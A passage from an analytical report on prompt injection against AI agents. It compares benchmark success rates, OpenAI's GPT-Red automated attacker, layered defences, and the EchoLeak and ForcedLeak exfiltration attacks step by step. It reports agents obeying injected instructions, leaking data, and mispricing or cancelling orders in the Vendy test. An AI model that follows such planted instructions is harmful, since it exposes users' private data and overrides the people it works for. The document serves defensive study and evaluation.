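Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban traced the group-chat result to OpenClaw's code, which assigned the user role to messages from anyone in the group and a separate role to tool output. A stranger's message therefore reached the model with the same authority as the owner's, even if the stranger's account had never been paired with the agent and could not message it privately.

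As with PromptFiction in Claude Desktop, the model had reason to obey because the application presented the attacker's text as the user's own. The 100% in the table reflects how OpenClaw handled chat in this configuration and provides almost no information about the five models.

Group chat also distorts the totals. Opus 4.6 followed the attacker in 18 cases, 15 of them group chats. Without the group chats, its rate falls to 3 of 154, or 1.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's falls only to 35 of 154, or 22.7%. Gemini's rate is then about twelve times that of Opus, up from less than three times. A company that chose a model by the total alone would underestimate how much the choice matters for email and files, and might not notice that changing models does not help with group chat.

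#### Small groups and local files

Four repository cases are too few to support a percentage. At 95% confidence, four successful attacks in four tries are compatible with a true rate as low as 40%, and two in four against Opus 4.6 with anything from 7% to 93%. The researchers present this row as a warning about severity, not an estimate of how common such failures are. The 15 chat cases are also few, but there the researchers found the cause in the code, which is better evidence than the count. Even zero successful attacks against Opus 4.6 in 50 local-file cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. The researchers did not repeat the runs, although the same attack can work on one run and fail on the next.

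Four of the five models followed an injection more often when they read it in a local file than in an email, which is important for agents with system-wide access. GLM-5 did so in 50% of cases for local files and 6% for emails. This may be because models treat a file on the user's disk as the user's own material, but *LivePI* does not test that explanation. If it is right, an outsider's document could become more dangerous once the user has downloaded it.

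### Why the rates do not compare

The competition's success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% are not directly comparable with LivePI's 10.7% to 29.6%, so they don't show that a real installation makes agents several times more vulnerable. The two studies had no models in common. Competition participants adapted their attacks to each reply, and every failed draft counted toward the rate, whereas LivePI used attacks fixed in advance and counted each once. LivePI also had no concealment rule, so an attack that succeeded there could have counted as a failure in the competition. LivePI's overall rate depends on how many cases the researchers wrote for each entry point. With 50 group-chat cases instead of 15, every model's overall rate would have been much higher even if the agents had behaved the same way.

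The success rate for a single model can vary widely between tests. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, but 4.7% of the time on one attempt in another Gray Swan test, which used stronger attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In an earlier Gray Swan competition, also covered by The Decoder, indirect injections worked 27.1% of the time. The rate in the later competition was about an eighth of that, at 3.2%, but the organisers had changed the scenarios and the definition of success as well as the models, so the drop doesn't measure improvement in the models alone.

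The choice of attacker can also favour one developer, because an attacker trained on one family of models may have learned weaknesses that another family doesn't share. Gray Swan tested a model called Beam with Shade, an automated attacker it had trained against Claude models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore advises caution in comparing Beam's results with those of other models.

#### INFUSE: the same model in different software

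*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how much the surrounding software matters. The researchers gave 19 models 40 long tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a system, and let each model run commands in an isolated environment. They planted 56 kinds of attack in the files and other output that the agent would encounter. In 26,220 runs without added defences, the average attack success rate across models was 19.6%.

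The researchers then took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had already succeeded and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two coding agents that people use. Only 102 of them, or 22.4%, succeeded again. Some of that fall would probably have occurred in any replay, because attacks that had worked once on the Claude and GPT models in the competition worked again at least half the time, but not always. Even so, the fall is large enough to suggest that a rate measured in one harness may be badly wrong for another.

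INFUSE reports success rates from 3.2% to 41.9% across models, and these also need careful interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but many of its runs ended early because they reached a spending limit. An agent that stops before it reads or acts on the attacker's text will appear resistant. Nguyen and colleagues warn against interpreting this low rate as robustness.

Each run was scored in two ways. The 19.6% figure comes from a language model that read the record of each run. Fixed checks, which looked for specific evidence such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server, gave an average of 15.4%. For some models, however, the checks gave a much higher rate than the language model did. GPT-5.4's rate was 12.6% according to the language model and 19.6% according to the checks. People who reviewed a sample of the runs found that the language model tended to miss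 compromises.

Users may not notice an attack, partly because an agent can follow injected instructions and still complete the user's task. GPT-5 followed the injected instructions in 26.3% of runs, but it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs that contained an attack. It often treated the attacker's instruction as a necessary step in the task and carried out both. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

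#### II-Bench: attacks that look harmless

*Invisible Ink Threats* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports the highest success rates, for injected requests that look like a normal part of the job. Its benchmark, II-Bench, has 444 cases in which an agent operating a computer looks for advice on installing software on copies of a discussion forum, a file-sharing service and a chat service. When the user's request was loosely worded, the injections' average success rate ranged from 51.8% to 90.5% across the seven models. When the user also specified the procedure to follow, the rate fell for every model, to between 36.9% and 73.9%.

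Some of the attacks asked the agent to post the contents of a local file where the attacker could read them. The files had three levels of sensitivity: ordinary documents, private files with account credentials and contacts, and critical system files such as the keys that control remote login. Across all three levels, the attacks succeeded in 61.2% of cases. This figure combines the levels, so it does not show whether the agents were more careful with a login key than with an ordinary document. Compliance also depended on the setting. With specific instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never complied with a file request on the forum, but it did so in 76.7% of cases on the chat service, where a simulated attacker talked to it.

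Two design choices raise these rates. The researchers placed each agent directly in front of the injected text, so no attack failed because the agent never found the text. They also counted an attempt to follow the instruction as a success, even if the agent didn't finish. This is a reasonable way to avoid rating an agent as safe just because it lacked the skill to complete the attack, but it means that 61.2% measures how often agents tried to follow the instruction, not the share of files an attacker would have received.

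Zhang and colleagues also tested whether asking the user helps. They let four of the models consult a simulated inexperienced user before a suspicious step. The simulated user usually approved, and three real people without expertise approved between 68.5% and 77.1% of the same requests. The attack success rate rose in all eight combinations of model and site, by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Part of the increase may be chance, because the researchers had selected combinations with comparatively low rates, which tend to rise on a second measurement. The approvals are still a problem for products that rely on confirmation, because a user who cannot tell a harmful installation step from a normal one is likely to approve it, and the agent then has the user's permission to continue.

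The four studies measured different things under the same name:

| Study | What the attacker faced | Source of the attacks | What counted as success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A model continuing a prepared conversation | People adapting to each reply | Harmful action, usually with a reply that hid it | 0.5–8.5% |
| LivePI | A complete OpenClaw installation | Fixed set of 169 cases | Attacker's goal achieved | 10.7–29.6% |
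| INFUSE | An agent running commands on long tasks | 56 fixed kinds of attack | Injection influenced the agent's actions | 3.2–41.9% |
| II-Bench | An agent placed in front of the injection | Fixed cases, some with a simulated attacker | Attempt to follow the instruction | 36.9–90.5% |

These success rates are most useful for comparisons within one study, where the attacks and scoring are the same. They don't estimate how often agents are compromised in everyday use, which also depends on how many attackers there are and what they try.

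### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, *n* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remainder:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^100). At the highest rate, 8.5%, ten attempts give about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10). The chance passes 50% on the 139th attempt at the lowest rate and on the eighth at the highest.

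Here *n* is the number of hostile messages, not the total number of messages the agent reads. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so most attackers can afford a hundred attempts. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, likewise argues that even moderate success rates add up to substantial risk as agents act more often.

#### When the formula gives too high a figure

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier failures provide no information about later ones. The competition results contradict this, because participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios but never in the other 24, despite about 12,000 attempts in total. An attacker who has failed a hundred times may be facing a scenario in which the model resists such attacks.

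As a rough illustration, if participants spread their attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios and the 24 unbroken ones were truly secure, the 0.5% average corresponds to a success rate of about 1.4% in the 13 weak scenarios and zero elsewhere. A hundred attempts in a weak scenario then have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. For a scenario picked at random, the chance is 27%, compared with the formula's 39%, and it can't exceed 35% however many attempts are made. In general, when fixed success rates differ between scenarios, putting their average into the formula overstates the chance of at least one success.

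Published results for repeated attempts fit this pattern. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted Anthropic's figures for two models from July 2026 in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). The Decoder gave figures for Opus 4.5 from the test with stronger attacks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface with up to 200 attempts. In each case the measured rate is lower than the formula predicts from a single attempt:

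| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

Rounding could explain part of the difference for Opus 5, but the other differences are too large for that. For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at ten attempts and far too high at a hundred, as one would expect if attacks succeed early on the easy cases and the difficult ones remain. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was 57.1%. More attempts still raised the success rate in all of these tests, though by less than the formula implies.

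#### When the formula gives too low a figure

The average success rate across all attempts doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who reuses an attack that has already worked. In the competition, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time. If repeated attempts were independent, an attacker with such an attack would therefore have a 75% or better chance of succeeding at least once in two more attempts at the same target.

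An attacker can practice on a private copy of the product, as Zenity Labs did with Comet. The victim's agent might then face a single attempt with a high chance of success, after hundreds of unseen failures.

An attacker may not need access to the model they are targeting. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken only weak models seldom worked on strong ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government centre that helped analyse the data, reports the same asymmetry. An attacker who doesn't know which model a target uses could therefore develop attacks on the most resistant one available.

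System-wide access helps this kind of attacker, because an agent that works with mail, files, chat and code encounters many different scenarios, and the attacker can choose the one where the agent is weakest. Opus 4.5's resistance in 24 scenarios would not protect a user whose agent also encounters one of the other 13. For that user, the 76% success rate after a hundred attempts is more relevant than the 27%.

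A test in which every attack fails still leaves some uncertainty about the true success rate. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If those attempts were independent, the true rate could still be up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 1.5%, 100 new attempts would have a 78% chance of producing at least one success.

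## Has training made models resistant?

A language model does not ignore instructions it finds in an email by default, so its developer has to train it to do so. One way is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and rewards it for resisting. People can write the attacks, which is known as red-teaming. But according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), people cannot write enough attacks, or varied enough ones, for training, so OpenAI trained a model to write them.

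### An attacker and defenders that learn together

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described on July 15, 2026, writes an injection, observes how the target model responds, and tries again. OpenAI trained it by self-play reinforcement learning, in which two sides compete and each learns behaviour that earns it a reward.

In each exercise, the defending model has an ordinary task, and GPT-Red controls one piece of what the defender will read, such as the body of an email or part of a local file. A rule defines what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes its original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find stronger or more varied attacks.

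OpenAI rewards the defender for completing its task as well as for resisting the attack, because a defender rewarded only for resistance could learn to stop work whenever it read something unusual, which would make it very secure but useless. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6, the model it trained with GPT-Red's attacks, for lost abilities and unnecessary refusals, and reports that its normal capabilities were unaffected.

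After training GPT-Red against models other than GPT-5.6, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way for each production model since GPT-5.3.

OpenAI had already trained an automated attacker against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, as *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes. The attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator, which ran the agent and returned a full record of its actions and private reasoning. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again. Outside attackers cannot see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has more information than they do. In one attack it found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI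 trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

### How strong is GPT-Red?

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. GPT-Red had not seen any of these scenarios in training, so its ability to find attacks extended beyond the exercises it had practised on.

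Both figures are shares of scenarios, so they cannot be compared with the competition's 3.2%, which is a share of attempts. OpenAI does not state how many attempts each side made. Part of the gap may be due to persistence, since a program can keep trying long after a person has given up. Real attackers can automate their attempts too, so this explanation offers defenders little reassurance.

GPT-Red also succeeded against an agent in use, Andon Labs' Vendy, which manages a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. Zenity Labs had rehearsed its attack on Comet in much the same way,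 but in this case a model rehearsed the attack.

In another test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from Codex CLI running GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios it had not trained on. It succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had simply prompted to attack.

### Direct and indirect results

OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing. Sol does worse against indirect injections, which are the concern for someone whose agent reads their mail and files. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, about one in 27. OpenAI added this figure on August 3 to the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and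 risks.

| OpenAI's test | Kind of injection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's attacks in new scenarios | Direct | Sol failed on 0.05% |
| "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks | Direct | Above 95% success against GPT-5.1, below 10% against Sol |
| Several benchmarks for developer tools and browsing | Indirect | Accuracy above 97% |
| Tests in the August system card | Indirect | 3.77% success against Sol, 3.32% against Terra, 2.94% against Luna |

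OpenAI calls the benchmarks in the third row "saturated", meaning its newest models score too well for the tests to be useful for comparing them. Accuracy above 97% means a failure rate below 3%, so Sol's 3.77% in August suggests that the later tests were harder. In July OpenAI called Sol its most robust model to date, but Terra and Luna, the other two GPT-5.6 models, did slightly better on these indirect attacks.

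The August figures still apply to the products with wide access, Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI put an updated Sol into ChatGPT three days after publishing the figures, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), those two products kept the earlier version.

### What a test against the training attacker cannot show

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, then measured its resistance with more of GPT-Red's attacks. The test scenarios were new to the model, so the result shows that its resistance carries over to new settings, but the attacker was the same. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-Red before GPT-5.6 reached its final form, so GPT-Red could not learn the final model's particular weaknesses.

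The measured rate is an average over the kinds of attack that GPT-Red happens to write:

measured rate = sum, over all kinds of attack, of (share of GPT-Red's attempts) × (success rate of that kind)

A kind of attack that GPT-Red never writes adds nothing to the total success rate, however well it works, and a rare kind adds almost nothing. If one attempt in 10,000 used a trick that always worked, it would add 0.01 percentage points, which fits easily within 0.05%. But an attacker who knew the trick would use it in every attempt and always succeed.

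Each round of OpenAI's training has worked against the attacks it included, but at least one stronger attacker has found more. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, and GPT-Red still broke it. The company writes that as it scaled up self-play, it kept finding new threats that could break existing models, and that further training then reduced them. The published results don't yet show whether the next attacker will find many weaknesses in GPT-5.6 or few. Training a new attacker against the finished model and measuring how much effort it needs would help answer this. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red for future models.

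An early version of GPT-Red discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which imitate a model's own reasoning and so exploit the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. The drop in the attacks' success rate from above 95% to below 10% could mean that newer models identify the source of a text better, or only that they have learned to recognise this one imitation.

Gray Swan also ran an outside test of indirect attacks, which produced the figures Schneier quoted. Sol's single-attempt rate in that test was 3.1%, close to the 3.77% in OpenAI's own test, but the two tests used different attacks and the similarity may be chance.

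### Models alone and models with safeguards

System cards are easy to misread because some figures describe a model alone and others describe it with the extra protections that a product adds. Only the first kind measures what training has achieved. Anthropic separated the two for its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, by using an attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. It made roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each figure:

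| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 was no more resistant than the model it replaced. Opus 4.5 did better, with an attack success rate 42% lower than Sonnet 4's, but the improved safeguards then blocked more than four-fifths of the attacks that still succeeded against it. All four models look about equally resistant in the last column, but a developer who used one without Anthropic's safeguards would face the rates in the first column.

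The gap was wider still in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. VentureBeat reports that, with step-by-step reasoning on, attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With reasoning off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. The same test does show progress between models without safeguards. The rate was 50.7% for the older Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not on sale at the time. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and the 8.0% for Opus 4.5 in the table come from separate tests and cannot be compared, so they do not mean that the newer model is weaker.

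Two months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. This would be strong evidence that training works if the model achieved it without added safeguards. With safeguards, it would be a much smaller change, because Opus 4.8 had already reached zero that way. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios, at 95% confidence.

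Gray Swan's test of indirect injections is a better basis for comparison because it covers models from different developers. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. The Opus 5 rate was a tenth of the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of about the same age.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released on September 22, 2026, as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is more cautious. It describes Opus 5.5's performance as similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it reports, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some kinds of malicious instruction.

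Resistance does not always improve from one release to the next. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reported the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that the card also showed Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Simula's researchers complained that Anthropic gave such setbacks little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be true, since a model can set a record on one test and slip on others. The results for Opus 5.5 therefore may not hold for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9.

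### Can the problem be solved?

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI both concluded, for different reasons, that prompt injection may never go away.

David C, writing for the NCSC, argues that language models have no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Developers can try to add one by detecting injections, training the model to prioritise real instructions, or marking outside text as data, but the underlying technology still lacks it. David C therefore sees a "good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and wants organisations to treat it as a permanent risk. A system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

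According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites but few sites had protected themselves. Better defaults took a decade of breaches to arrive. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications, and prompt injection could follow the same pattern without ever getting an equally good fix.

OpenAI argues that attackers will keep adapting, so prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". It is still optimistic, and expects that finding attacks first, training against them and fixing the surrounding software will make each successful attack take more effort. Its stated goal is for users to trust an agent as they would a competent colleague who understands security.

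Seven months later, some people thought the outlook had changed. In a comment that Willison (2026) posted on July 25, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and that he found this more exciting than its other test scores. The Decoder's headline made a stronger claim. Optimists argue that security rarely depends on a guarantee. People use email although some scams get through, and if injections become rare and hard enough, most attackers will look for easier targets.

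David C's argument rules out a guarantee but sets no minimum failure rate, so it is consistent with falling rates. A model with no firm boundary between instructions and data might fail on one attack in ten or one in a million. Optimists can accept that there will never be a guarantee and still disagree with David C about whether a low measured rate is enough to rely on. That depends partly on who chooses the attacks. An agent that failed only by accident, 0.2% of the time, would be dependable for many purposes, but an attacker looks for the failures and repeats them.

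A success rate that is acceptable to one user may not be acceptable to a vendor with millions of users. An attacker who sent one message as good as those in Gray Swan's test to each of 100,000 agents would expect about 200 successes at Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, and about 3,100 at Sol's. These figures are only illustrative, since everyday attacks may be much weaker than Gray Swan's. The comparison with scams is also imperfect, because people differ in what deceives them, while thousands of agents may run the same model. A message that works on one agent therefore has a good chance of working on many others.

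The risk also depends on what a successful attack can do:

expected loss = hostile messages × attack success rate × damage per success

Training reduces only the chance that an attack succeeds. If it makes attacks a tenth as likely to succeed, but the user responds by connecting accounts where a successful attack would do a hundred times the damage, the expected loss rises tenfold. The case that the remaining risk is manageable is therefore strongest for an agent whose access stays narrow while its model improves. OpenAI recommends Atlas's logged-out mode and advises users against broad requests, such as telling the agent to review their email and "take whatever action is needed".

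## Why have several defences failed against the same injection?

Some injections still work on a well-trained model, so companies put other protections around it. One might scan incoming text, another might remove links from the model's answers, and a third might restrict where data can go. Security engineers call this layered defence, or defence in depth. An attacker has to get past every layer to succeed.

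In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks that got past every defence they encountered. EchoLeak exposed internal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, and ForcedLeak exposed customer records through Salesforce's Agentforce.

### The assumption of independence

Suppose a product has four layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next, and the rates multiply:

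0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Only one attack in 10,000 gets through. But if all four layers miss the same attacks, the last three add nothing and 10% get through. The general formula covers both cases:

chance that all miss = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that the first two did) × …

Testing each layer separately doesn't reveal these conditional rates, and a small overlap in the attacks they miss can change the rates a great deal. In the table below, each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall. A certain share of attacks gets past all four layers, and the layers fail independently on the rest.

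| Share of attacks that every layer misses | Attacks that get past all four |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 10% |

With a shared blind spot of 1%, four layers stop about as many attacks as two independent ones. A fifth layer with the same blind spot would only lower the share of attacks that get through from 1.01% to 1.00%. Dependence between layers can also help the defender. If engineers design the second layer to catch what the first one misses, fewer than one attack in 10,000 might get through.

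Models can share weaknesses too. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others. A second model checking the first one's work would therefore probably miss far more of the attacks that got past the first than its average miss rate suggests.

Attackers can also make several defences fail at once. Once they find a blind spot, they can send only attacks that fall within it. They may be able to work on one layer at a time. If each try has a 10% chance of passing a layer, passing one takes ten tries on average. An attacker who can see which layer stopped an attempt, and keep the parts that worked, needs about 40 tries to pass four independent layers. Without that feedback, the attacker needs 10,000 tries on average.

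#### Two kinds of layer

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) divides its defences into probabilistic and deterministic layers. Probabilistic layers make an attack less likely to succeed. They include Spotlighting, which marks outside text to help the model distinguish it from the user's request, and Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injections. Deterministic layers are fixed rules, such as file permissions or blocks on known ways of sending data out. Microsoft prefers these where possible because they can guarantee that a particular attack fails.

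Defences that rely on language models may have learned from similar text, so wording that misleads one could mislead them all. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues warn in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) that even a system in which several agents must agree before acting remains open to "correlated failures". Published filters have also done worse against attackers who adapt to them than against fixed sets of attacks. Wording does not affect a file permission, so combining model-based defences with permissions should make them less likely to fail together.

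Adding layers also has drawbacks. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a guide for developers, lists added complexity, delays and legitimate actions that a filter blocks by mistake. If four layers each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 3.9% of legitimate requests.

### EchoLeak: four protections in Microsoft 365 Copilot

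Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office applications. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches material that the employee has permission to open, adds relevant passages to the context and writes an answer. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that a stranger's email could make Copilot leak that material. The attack crossed four boundaries:

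1. The attacker sent an email to an employee, which put outside text in the company's mail system.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about something at work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, so both were in the same context.
3. Copilot followed the attacker's instructions and included internal data in its answer.
4. When the employee's application displayed the answer, the data went to the attacker's server.

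The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, names four protections that failed to stop this:

| Protection | Purpose | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile instructions from reaching the model | A trained model judges incoming text |
| Link removal | Keep links to outside sites out of Copilot's answers | Software edits the answer |
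| Content security policy | Prevent the page from loading material from unapproved sites | The browser checks a list of permitted sites |
| Source references | Tell the user which material Copilot used | The answer names its sources |

Copilot also had a limit on access, which held throughout. Microsoft points out in its security documentation that an injection can reach only data the user has permission to see, but that was the data the attacker wanted. According to Ravia, anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the whole chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the mailbox, cloud storage, Office files, internal sites or Teams chats. The limit therefore provides little protection for an employee with wide access.

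#### Why the protections failed together

EchoLeak got past several defences because the attackers looked for a gap in each one and combined what they found. A single technical blind spot does not explain the failures, since a classifier and a browser's list of permitted sites work in unrelated ways. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said the team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

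*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, concludes that the protections failed under "modest adversarial pressure". Three months of work by specialists is a lot for one attack, but it is less of a barrier when thousands of companies use the product, because the attacker does the work once and can then send the same email to all of them.

Each of the protections also tried to catch the attack at one point, while Copilot continued to put strangers' emails and internal documents into the same context. Gruss called this mixing of trusted and untrusted data the "basic design flaw". Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside an organisation directs the model to private data without the user's consent. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

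#### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 but found related problems in May. It then completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, the same day the flaw received the public identifier CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers and the company was adding further layers of defence.

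Microsoft has published few details of the fix. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes some links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it. They also mention new options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain situations. Those options would separate strangers' text from internal data, but they would also leave relevant emails out of some answers.

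Aim's own accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter question-and-answer page, attributes the problem to Copilot's default configuration and notes that organisations can tell Copilot to ignore external email. Both could be right if Microsoft introduced that setting with the fix, but neither account says when it was introduced.

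Reddy and Gujral also judged how eight possible defences would perform against each step of the attack. They expected four to prevent the final leak: a list of permitted addresses, a strict browser policy, a controlled route for loading images, and human review. They ran no experiments, and their judgements are not fully consistent. They argue that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but in their table they do not mark a similar restriction as stopping the leak. Human review depends on the reviewer, and the inexperienced users in Zhang and colleagues' tests approved most of the harmful requests they saw.

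### ForcedLeak: a lapsed domain in Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep customer records, and Agentforce is its platform for building agents that work with those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves what a visitor enters in a public web form as a sales lead, a record of a possible customer. Noma Security found a flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, through which such a form could expose the rest of the database. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on. Its severity score was 9.4 out of 10.

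The attack crossed these boundaries:

1. An outsider filled in a company's public form and included instructions for the agent. Salesforce stored the entry with the company's other leads.
2. An employee later asked the agent a routine question about the lead, which brought the outsider's text into the context.
3. The agent followed the instructions and collected customer records.
4. The agent's output sent the records to an address on Salesforce's list of permitted destinations.

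Salesforce kept that list to prevent such leaks, but one domain on it had expired. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma's finding that the domain had become available for purchase. It cost $5, according to Brodt and colleagues. Any buyer would have owned a destination that Salesforce's software still trusted.

In the third step, the model wrongly followed a stranger's instructions. The fourth step failed because nobody had renewed the domain or removed it from the list. The software found the address on the list and allowed the request, as designed. A more capable model would not have corrected the list, and the same oversight could weaken a website that uses no AI.

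A miss rate such as 10% is a poor description of a fixed rule like this one. While a trusted party owned the domain, the list could block every request to an unlisted site. Once the domain expired, the list offered no protection against whoever bought it. The model and the rule's code had not changed, so repeating an old test of either would not have revealed the problem. Comet's block on local files had a different weakness, because it did not cover some of the ways to reach those files.

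Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by September 8, Salesforce had regained control of the domain and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce's output. Noma published its findings on September 25. The repair acts on the last step of the attack, so it can stop a leak even if the agent has already obeyed the attacker.

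It also gives customers a list to maintain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators must add every outside domain their agents need, or those agents may stop working properly. Administrators therefore have an immediate reason to add domains but no comparable reason to remove old ones. A company that never reviews its list could leave an old domain on it, as Salesforce did.

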